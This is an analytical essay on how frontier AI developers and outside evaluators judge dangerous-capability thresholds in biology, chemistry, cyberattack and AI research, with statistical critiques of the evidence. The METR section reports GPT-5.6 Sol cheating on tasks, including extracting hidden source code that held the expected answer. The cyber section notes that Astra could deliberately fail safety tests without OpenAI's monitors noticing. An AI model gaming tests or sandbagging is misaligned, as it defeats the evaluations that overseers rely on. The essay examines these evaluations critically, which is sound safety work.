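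For the AAV task, Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished virus shells, and the model estimated the chance that each would assemble. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using only its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than the protein-prediction model whose score is the pass mark. It did slightly worse than Opus 5 in two of the five conditions, both of which supplied training data from a different type of AAV. Anthropic read both models' reasoning and saw no sign of a real loss of ability. No people have taken this test, so there is no expert score to compare with the model's.

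These tests would have been good evidence that the model was below CB-2 only if it had failed. It passed both, so Anthropic had to base that verdict on evidence from people.

### Five teams and a few experts

Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, ran a tabletop exercise in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with someone experienced in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

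The specialist teams scored slightly higher because they noticed small technical problems, including one that the model had missed. But the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees.

This exercise comes closer than any other evidence in the card to testing for CB-2, and it suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise. But five teams are too few to show much. There are only ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, luck alone would produce that ranking 10% of the time. The gap between average scores would have to be nearly three standard deviations to be significant. The graders' inability to tell the two kinds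 of team apart is therefore only slight evidence that the teams were equally good.

The specialists were also not among the world's leading experts, and nobody had to carry out a plan. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but nobody tested this.

In separate sessions, experts in biological and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped. Two of the three chemistry experts rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0, a very weak assistant. The three ratings average 2, with a 95% interval of ±4.3 points, which is wider than the whole scale. Three ratings are too few to tell whether the expert who gave 0 was stricter than the others, less practised with the model, or working on a problem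 it handles badly.

Biology experts who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower, while Anthropic saw modest gains across its evaluations as a whole. No expert has yet given any model a 4. These ratings are the closest thing to a test score behind the CB-2 verdict, but the small panels limit what they can show. If 63% of qualified chemists would give the model a 4, a panel of three would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. A panel of ten would have the same 5% chance if 26% of qualified experts would give it a 4.

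### The weaknesses behind the CB-2 verdict

Anthropic gives four weaknesses as its reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2:

- It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- It built on the user's framing instead of challenging it, and it played down obstacles until the user pressed the point.
- It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, although it almost never invented a citation.
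- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and its laboratory plans ignored limits on space and staff.

These are reasonable grounds for the verdict. A team without a leading specialist needs someone to supply ideas and to notice when a plan will fail. But CB-2 concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, so a weakness in the model matters only if the team cannot make up for it. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. A well-resourced team would probably include such people, even without a world-leading specialist.

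The model's lack of original ideas is harder for a team to work around. Specialists and generalists reported that the model did not supply ideas they lacked. Anthropic found that better prompts and harnesses reduced the failures but left gaps in ideas and knowledge.

The evidence on originality is mixed. Anthropic wrote in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that its models were "positing novel hypotheses" in the life sciences. Both accounts can be true if the model produces many ideas and a knowledgeable person picks out the few good ones. The red teamers described something like this when they said they needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. The verdict would then depend on how much expertise that takes, which Anthropic did not measure.

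Anthropic could measure this weakness by collecting 20 plans for a harmless research problem from people using the model and 20 from leading specialists, then asking graders who don't know the source which plans contain a new and workable idea. If 2 of the plans made with the model and 10 of the specialists' plans did, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Anthropic would also have to decide beforehand how small the gap must be for it to consider the threshold crossed.

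Anthropic holds its verdict "with some uncertainty". It suspects the red teamers saw somewhat worse performance than the final model would have given, because they used the helpful-only version. However, it found similar weaknesses in the final model. It also warns that short tests may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive, and that even experienced researchers find it hard to get a model's best scientific work. All three problems would make the model look less capable than it is.

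Anthropic had been less sure of the same judgement about the previous model, Mythos 5. In June it called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 at least as useful for science, so the concern presumably applies to it too.

### Objections from outside reviewers

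The outside reviewers on LessWrong who criticised the three-person chemistry panel agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They object that the case depends so heavily on a few people's judgement, and suspect that the human evaluations involved fewer than ten experts. They also expect such slow evaluations to become impractical as models improve faster, and they knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

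The reviewers' other technical objection concerns the budget for the RNA task. They price the model's one million tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of work cost $300 to $750 per person, or 6 to 15 times as much as the model's tokens, which is higher than their own estimate of 2 to 10 times.

A larger budget would not change this verdict, because the model already passed and a pass does not establish CB-2. The objection matters more for later models, because if the test understates every model's ability, Anthropic may be late to notice that one has overtaken the best people.

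The reviewers are also highly concerned about the lack of independent assessment. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before its release, but Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside assessment for biology and chemistry. Outsiders produced some of the evidence. Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise and Dyno graded the RNA task, but Anthropic does not report that either reviewed all the evidence for the verdict.

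The reviewers want an outside body to see all the non-public data, question the company and publish its own conclusion, much as SecureBio did for a recent Anthropic risk report. Independent review is especially useful here because nobody can recalculate the CB-2 verdict from published scores.

### The same verdict on newer Claude models

Three weeks after releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5. It found that Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Because this reasoning relies on the earlier verdict, any error in that verdict carries over. The word "several" also leaves open whether the model improved on the other weaknesses, and a series of modest improvements could eventually cross the threshold without any one of them looking decisive. Anthropic's *Introducing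 Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the model's outside testers before release, and both had also helped test Mythos 5.1.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again found that it had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a larger tabletop exercise, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. The highest-rated report came from a team of specialists, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

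The feasibility scores support the verdict better than anything in the Mythos 5.1 tabletop exercise does, because they are low in absolute terms and do not depend on comparing a few teams. By contrast, experts in the Mythos 5.1 red teaming judged the scenarios they had developed with the model to be largely feasible. Different tasks and scales could partly explain the gap, but people may also give higher ratings to plans they helped write.

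Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This large increase in time saved matters much less under CB-2 than it would have under the wording Anthropic used until May.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asks how high a number would have changed it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he doubts that this evaluation method will detect the change in advance. If feasibility scores rose from 3 to 6 in the next exercise, Anthropic could reasonably argue for either verdict unless it had set a threshold beforehand.

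### OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. This looks much like Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, since High and CB-1 both concern known weapons. The upper thresholds differ more, because a model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, while CB-2 requires it to replace the expert. A model that greatly helped leading specialists but could not replace them might therefore cross only OpenAI's threshold.

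OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of evaluations for High and Critical. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in the life sciences, lists eight biological and chemical tests. Four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge, which seem most relevant to High. The other four include predicting how altered proteins and virus shells will behave, which is closer to the design work involved in Critical. One of these is an AAV prediction test, so OpenAI and Anthropic now use similar tasks as evidence about novel weapons.

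OpenAI has tended to tie its verdicts more directly to test results. It wrote that the biological and chemical evaluations of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an earlier life-sciences model, "met our threshold for High capability while falling below the threshold for Critical". Readers can check a claim like this if the company publishes the scores and thresholds.

OpenAI is also trying to measure some of the abilities that Anthropic's experts could only describe. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of EUREKA-Bench, a test in which a model must invent prediction methods in computational biology. Each method is graded separately for how well it works and how new it is, so originality can't make up for a useless idea. This comes close to testing the weakness in ideas that Anthropic's CB-2 verdict depends on. OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

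In another exploratory test, Bio-Probe, the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model should not have seen the answers in training. But with only 21 results, a model that judged 14 correctly would have a Wilson interval of 45% to 83%, so it might be no better than a coin toss. Results from the same academic may also be related, which would widen the interval.

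Unlike Mythos 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra had a published outside assessment of its biological abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on October 26, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Because this finding is relative to earlier models, it supports the High rating only to the extent that those models were themselves below Critical.

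During its review, SecureBio found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests on SecureBio's DNA-screening test when OpenAI's separate biological filters were off. In response, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. An outside reviewer with early access can therefore find problems while the developer still has time to fix them, even if the review lasts less than three weeks and doesn't determine which side of a threshold the model is on.

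## Cyberattack: checking the verdict on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack. The verdict has good support, but little of it comes from a test score. Astra got full marks on a test of exploiting known flaws, but the Critical level mainly concerns unknown ones. More direct evidence comes from a few attacks in which Astra broke real, well-protected software. A UK government test in December further supported the verdict.

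### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, citing a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments but giving no score or pass mark. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported 25 days later that the model met the threshold.

A company needs less evidence to say that it can't rule out an ability than to say that the model has it. It can't rule out the ability as long as there is a realistic chance that the model has it. To conclude that the model has it, the company needs results that a model below the threshold would be very unlikely to produce.

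A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first ability.

| Evidence | Result for Astra | Bearing on the Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | 100% | Shows skill at exploiting flaws, but not at finding them |
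| OpenAI's own version, with 20 newer flaws | Much higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol | Same limit, though Astra also found and used two unknown flaws |
| Expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks | Direct evidence, from two systems |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, describes the threshold more loosely, saying that Astra can do this work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed an expert's advice at every tenth step would fit that description but not "without human intervention".

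### What a full score on ExploitBench shows

For each item in ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with a short description of the flaw and the fix engineers later made, but no example of a working exploit. Because the fix shows where the flaw is, the test measures how well the model can exploit flaws and barely measures how well it can find them.

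Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 milestones, called flags, on five levels. Each of the last two columns counts the flaws on which a model earned at least one flag at that column's level in any of three runs.

| Level | Flags | What the model has to show | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 2 | It can reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 3 | It can trigger the flaw | 27 | 37 |
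| 3 | 4 | It has some control inside the engine's sandbox | 13 | 35 |
| 2 | 5 | It has some control outside that sandbox | 2 | 21 |
| 1 (highest) | 2 | It can take over the program and run its own code | 1 | 18 |

A program does all the grading. For the higher levels, it sets new random values each time and checks whether the exploit handles them, so a model gets no credit for just claiming success or memorising an answer. An exploit must also work in all three rounds. These requirements should make false successes rare. An exploit that works 80% of the time would pass only about half of these checks, but models can submit as often as they like, so the strictness probably doesn't lower capable models' scores much.

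In May 2026, scores on the test were still well below the maximum. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 flags without prompts to continue, while GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30 in OpenAI's own harness. Less than four months later, Astra had reached the maximum.

If Astra fully exploited all 41 flaws, and they are a fair sample of known V8 flaws, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 93% of others like them. This estimate doesn't apply to other software. The test also runs the engine on its own, so a model doesn't have to get past the browser's outer sandbox. Like any saturated score, 100% gives only a lower limit on Astra's ability.

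The meaning of 100% also depends on the scoring rule. If the best of three runs counts, as in Lee and Brumley's table, a model that succeeded in 60% of its runs on each flaw would average about 94%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many runs went into the score.

OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen solutions during training. All 41 flaws were public, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each, which gives researchers a reason to write one. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. With only 20 flaws, a difference between models must be large to be convincing. If GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 5 of them, Astra would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

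While working on the known flaws in this second test, Astra found two that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit. This unplanned result makes the run a slightly less clean measure of how well Astra exploits a given flaw, but it is the most useful result from the test because it is better evidence about the Critical level than the score is.

### What one demonstration can settle

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software. Suppose also that a model with this ability succeeds in half of all expert-led attempts, while a model without it appears to succeed in 1%, perhaps because an expert gave too much away. One success then raises the chance that the model has the ability to about 93%, while one failure lowers it only to about 11%.

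More failures would lower it further, but only if they were independent. If they all had the same cause, such as a poor harness, the tenth would add almost nothing to the first. A model can also hide an ability by failing on purpose. In OpenAI's own safety tests, Astra could do this when pushed to, without the company's monitors noticing. Failures are therefore less reliable evidence than a working exploit that other people have checked, which a model can't fake.

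Evaluators still need to check that a demonstration used a new flaw against a target with its normal protections, and record how much people helped. OpenAI said it was reporting the two V8 flaws to the engine's maintainers, who can confirm that they were new. OpenAI describes the browser and operating system tests as "expert-led" but does not say how much the experts steered the model, which matters because the threshold excludes human intervention.

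These demonstrations show that Astra can break into some hardened systems. The threshold requires "many", which hand-picked examples alone cannot establish, regardless of their number. If OpenAI had chosen 20 hardened systems at random and Astra had broken into 10, the 95% interval for its success rate on such systems would be 30% to 70%, and readers could decide whether that counts as many. Without such a sample, OpenAI had to judge how far its examples generalise. The verdict therefore rests mainly on a few demonstrations and that judgement, and less on the perfect score.

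### An outside test with room at the top

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a better picture of breadth. Working with OpenAI, Irregular ran the model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The challenges have four levels of predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
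| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The 95% intervals for the two totals are 11% to 20% and 32% to 45%, so the improvement is clearly real. Neither model scores near the top or the bottom of the test.

The difficulty labels are less reliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. The experts who predicted the difficulty seem to have judged it by what people find hard, or guessed wrong. That makes it hard to tell how much ability an Elite challenge requires, and therefore how far Astra is from solving one.

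In these tests, Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. It also exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a complete attack would have needed another step. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

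Irregular's failures appear to conflict with the successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system that OpenAI's experts reported. The two companies may use "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have brought out more of the model's ability. OpenAI's successes, if they hold up to checking, are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures about whether Astra can carry out such attacks at all. Irregular's results are the best published evidence about whether it can do so against many systems, and they leave real doubt. Someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated Astra High.

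### Twelve runs on one network

A test in December came closer to the second way to reach Critical, attacking a hardened target from a high-level goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a small and weakly defended range. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a way in. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a path by themselves.

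AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs and the median time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

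An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable if the problem was in fact unrelated to the model's performance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs on this network, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate there is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, which gives a lower bound of 76%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce that bound to 66%, which is still high.

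The upper limit on GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate depends on how many times it tried. If it failed all 12 of 12 attempts, the limit would be 22%, and if it failed all three of three, 63%. But even three failures would be enough to show that it was weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models were equally good, and there were 12 successes and 3 failures between them, all three failures would be GPT-5.6 Sol's by chance only once in 455 times.

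All these limits apply to one network. Repeating the test 12 times shows that the models' success on Zero Energy wasn't luck, but it doesn't show how they would do on a different network with similar security. If we treat each network as one item, the models have solved one out of one, which supports a 95% lower limit of only 5% on the share of such networks they could break into. A few runs on each of ten different networks would have been much stronger evidence about hardened targets in general.

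The test was also easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model extra access (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better. But it did make the network they broke into less secure than the one AISI had designed. Running the models again without the error would show how much it mattered.

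The lack of defenders may matter more. A real security team would have had a median of more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found hardly any progress in evading detection, with Astra succeeding 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra's gains in other skills may therefore overstate its gains against an actively defended network.

According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. That seems right for the second condition, if "hardened targets" includes networks without active defenders. But GPT-6 Astra had been public for almost three months when the results appeared. If OpenAI had wrongly rated it High in September, this test would have come too late to affect the release.

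### From never to always

Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models about as clearly as a test can, but it provides much less evidence about where the Critical threshold is.

Suppose the threshold for Critical is breaking into a network like Zero Energy half the time. On the ability scale from item response theory, with a steepness of 1, a model that succeeds in all twelve attempts is at least 1.3 units above the threshold, and one that fails all twelve would be at least 1.3 units below it. AISI's results therefore show only that the threshold is somewhere in a gap of at least 2.5 units, which contains no tested model.

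This didn't matter for GPT-6 Astra, which was well above the range's difficulty. It will matter for the next model that falls in the gap, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one. If that model's true success rate were 40%, it would still succeed in at least 6 of 12 attempts about a third of the time. And if breaking into Zero Energy is easier than the attacks the threshold describes, the Astra models might be below the threshold too.

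The time and cost figures show a difference between the models that the success rate no longer shows. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less. With a limit of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded about half the time, and GPT-6 Astra less often. AISI could report success rates at several spending limits, scores that give credit for partial progress, and results on the ranges it built between The Last Ones and Zero Energy. OpenAI would still have to say which of these results corresponds to Critical.

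### Comparing OpenAI's levels with Anthropic's

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on the day OpenAI announced its finding on Astra. Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattack, but it sorts its models into cyber tiers. It placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier and judged that the model was nearing the higher one.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their levels separately, and nobody has shown that the boundaries match, so this may not be a case of a High model approaching Critical. Mythos 5.1 could be below Anthropic's boundary and above OpenAI's. The consequences differ too, because only OpenAI's framework ties required safeguards to a cyber threshold.

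ExploitBench is the only test on which both companies have published a score. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 74% of the flags, or 79% when prompted to continue, while Astra captured 100%. This suggests that Astra is better at exploiting known V8 flaws, but part of the gap could come from scoring, because Anthropic averaged five runs per flaw and OpenAI may have counted only the best run. When Mythos Preview could fully exploit a flaw, it typically did so in two runs out of three, and Lee and Brumley's rule counts each such flaw as a complete success.

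Even a fair comparison on this test would only rank the two models. It wouldn't show whether Mythos 5.1 is "nearing" the higher tier, as Anthropic says, because that depends on where the tier begins. If a model at that boundary would average 80% on ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 is close to it. If such a model would average 100%, as Astra did, the scores can't show how far away Mythos 5.1 is.

Zero Energy would be a better common test, because an outside body runs it and could give both companies' models the same budget and starting access. The published results so far cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test others. If Mythos 5.1 failed all twelve attempts, that would confirm that it is well behind Astra, at least on this network. Success on all twelve would suggest that the companies label similar abilities differently. Five or six successes would be the most informative result,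 because Mythos 5.1 would then be the first model known to fall inside the gap.

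## Autonomy and AI research: time horizons, indexes and measured speed-up

The thresholds for AI research are harder to test than those for cyberattack, because they describe the work of a whole company. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if a model could replace the company's research staff, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Evaluators can measure the length of the tasks a model completes alone, or how fast successive models improve. In 2026 neither measurement was precise enough to show which side of the threshold the leading models were on.

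### How METR computes a time horizon

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and takes a typical time from the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody has done the task. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

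Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two is as big a step as from ten to twenty.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a steepness of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. With such a shallow curve, a modest change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

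METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap. It draws tasks and runs at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. METR also resamples whole families of related tasks, which accounts for the grouping that ordinary intervals miss. But the interval leaves out any error that affects every resample equally. For example, if METR's human testers were twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

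The upper end of the interval is often very high because a strong model fails few of the available tasks. If a resample leaves out most of those failures, there is little data left to locate the point where the curve falls to 50%. METR attributed Opus 4.5's upper limit of more than 20 hours to this kind of noise. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, a nearly fivefold range.

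### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to score better without solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

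| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. A few runs can produce a gap this large. Suppose a model makes one run on each of five 16-hour tasks, solving one honestly, failing one and cheating on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the curve had a steepness of 0.4 and were fitted to these tasks alone, the model's time horizon would be about 1.5, 16 or 170 hours, respectively.

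Each rule for scoring cheating can mislead. Counting it as failure makes sense for a threshold about research, because a researcher who fakes results is of little use. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut, so this rule can understate its ability. Leaving the runs out makes the model look too capable if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. In METR's test, this rule also left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures skill at finding loopholes, and it put the horizon well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

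METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even the standard rule depends on detecting the cheating, and METR thinks prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would be more informative than choosing among the three rules.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. This reasoning works as long as those models are clearly below Critical, but it would not reveal whether the best models were gradually approaching the threshold together. Even a perfect measurement of the model's time horizon would not have settled the question, because OpenAI has never said what horizon corresponds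 to Critical. METR adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Too few long tasks

Besides cheating, a shortage of hard tasks makes models difficult to measure. In the same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly. It could not, and said it would need more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

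A model can also succeed at a test task without producing useful work. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because these horizons were extrapolated rather than measured, but a gap that large would matter more than any of the intervals above.

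### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic dropped its automated AI research tasks and relied mainly on its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1. It also used a capability index, the CoBench test and a set of internal measures that it mostly keeps secret.

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks rather than single questions, and gives each model one ability score. Anthropic fixes the scale by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. Anthropic published these scores with Mythos 5.1:

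| Model | Benchmarks, apparently | Index score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 46 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on LessWrong. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier pace, which would have been about 15 points a year. At that earlier pace, Mythos 5.1's lead of 1.25 points over Opus 5 is worth about a month of progress, while its interval of 10.8 points covers more than eight months.

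The intervals overlap almost completely, but the overlap exaggerates the uncertainty about which model is better. The models share many benchmarks, so a paired interval for the difference between two of them would probably be narrower.

The intervals for each model's absolute score may be too narrow, though. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the middle 95% of the results. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so their results vary too little. If the benchmarks are a sample from a larger collection, this method gives an interval for a simple average that is only about half as wide as it should be. The same may be roughly true of the index, unless Anthropic corrected for it.

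### How soon the index could detect a doubling

Suppose that the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and that Anthropic adds a new model to the index every two months. Suppose also that each score has an independent error of 2 points and that the earlier pace is known exactly. With three models, covering four months, a two-sided 5% test would have a 42% chance of detecting the change. With four models, covering six months, the chance would be 80%. If the error were 4 points, reaching 80% would take seven models and a year, during which the company would make as much progress as it previously made in two years.

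A single jump in ability can look like a faster pace of progress until several more models are released. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend in April 2026. In September, Anthropic described this as a one-time event that raised the whole trend line, after which progress continued at its usual rate. METR's data from later models are evidence against a jump with no change in pace. But dprkay finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well. The difference matters for the threshold because a one-time jump does not count as a sustained doubling.

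Outsiders are at a further disadvantage because they see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. He reports that estimates of the pace rose from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, in September, to about 1.7 and then 1.9 times. An acceleration may therefore appear first in models that only the developer can test.

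### CoBench and the judgement of staff

On CoBench, which tests how well models diagnose past problems in Anthropic's systems, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 and somewhat above Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff, however, found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 scored lower because it tends to run shorter investigations with the same token budget. In an earlier run with a different set of problems, Mythos 5 had also scored somewhat below the older Mythos Preview.

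These reversals make CoBench unreliable for ranking models of similar ability. They are less of a problem for Anthropic's main claim that all these models are well below its 85% mark for replacing researchers. Anthropic doubts that the shorter investigations had much effect on Mythos 5.1's absolute score.

CoBench also tests only the first part of the threshold. A model could double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while scoring below 85% at diagnosing old problems. Anthropic has changed the set of problems between runs, so the published scores don't form a trend that readers could use to estimate a pace.

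Anthropic gives most weight to its staff's experience, as it did for earlier models. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February case and criticised its survey of 16 employees for its small sample, question framing and limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, but this makes little difference to the estimate. If all 16 employees had said no, the 95% upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes would be 17%, and with 15 it would be 18%. The more serious problem is that all the employees might be wrong in the same direction, which a larger survey would not fix.

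METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Based on Anthropic's original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Such evidence arrives too late to help decide whether to release a model.

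### From faster researchers to faster progress

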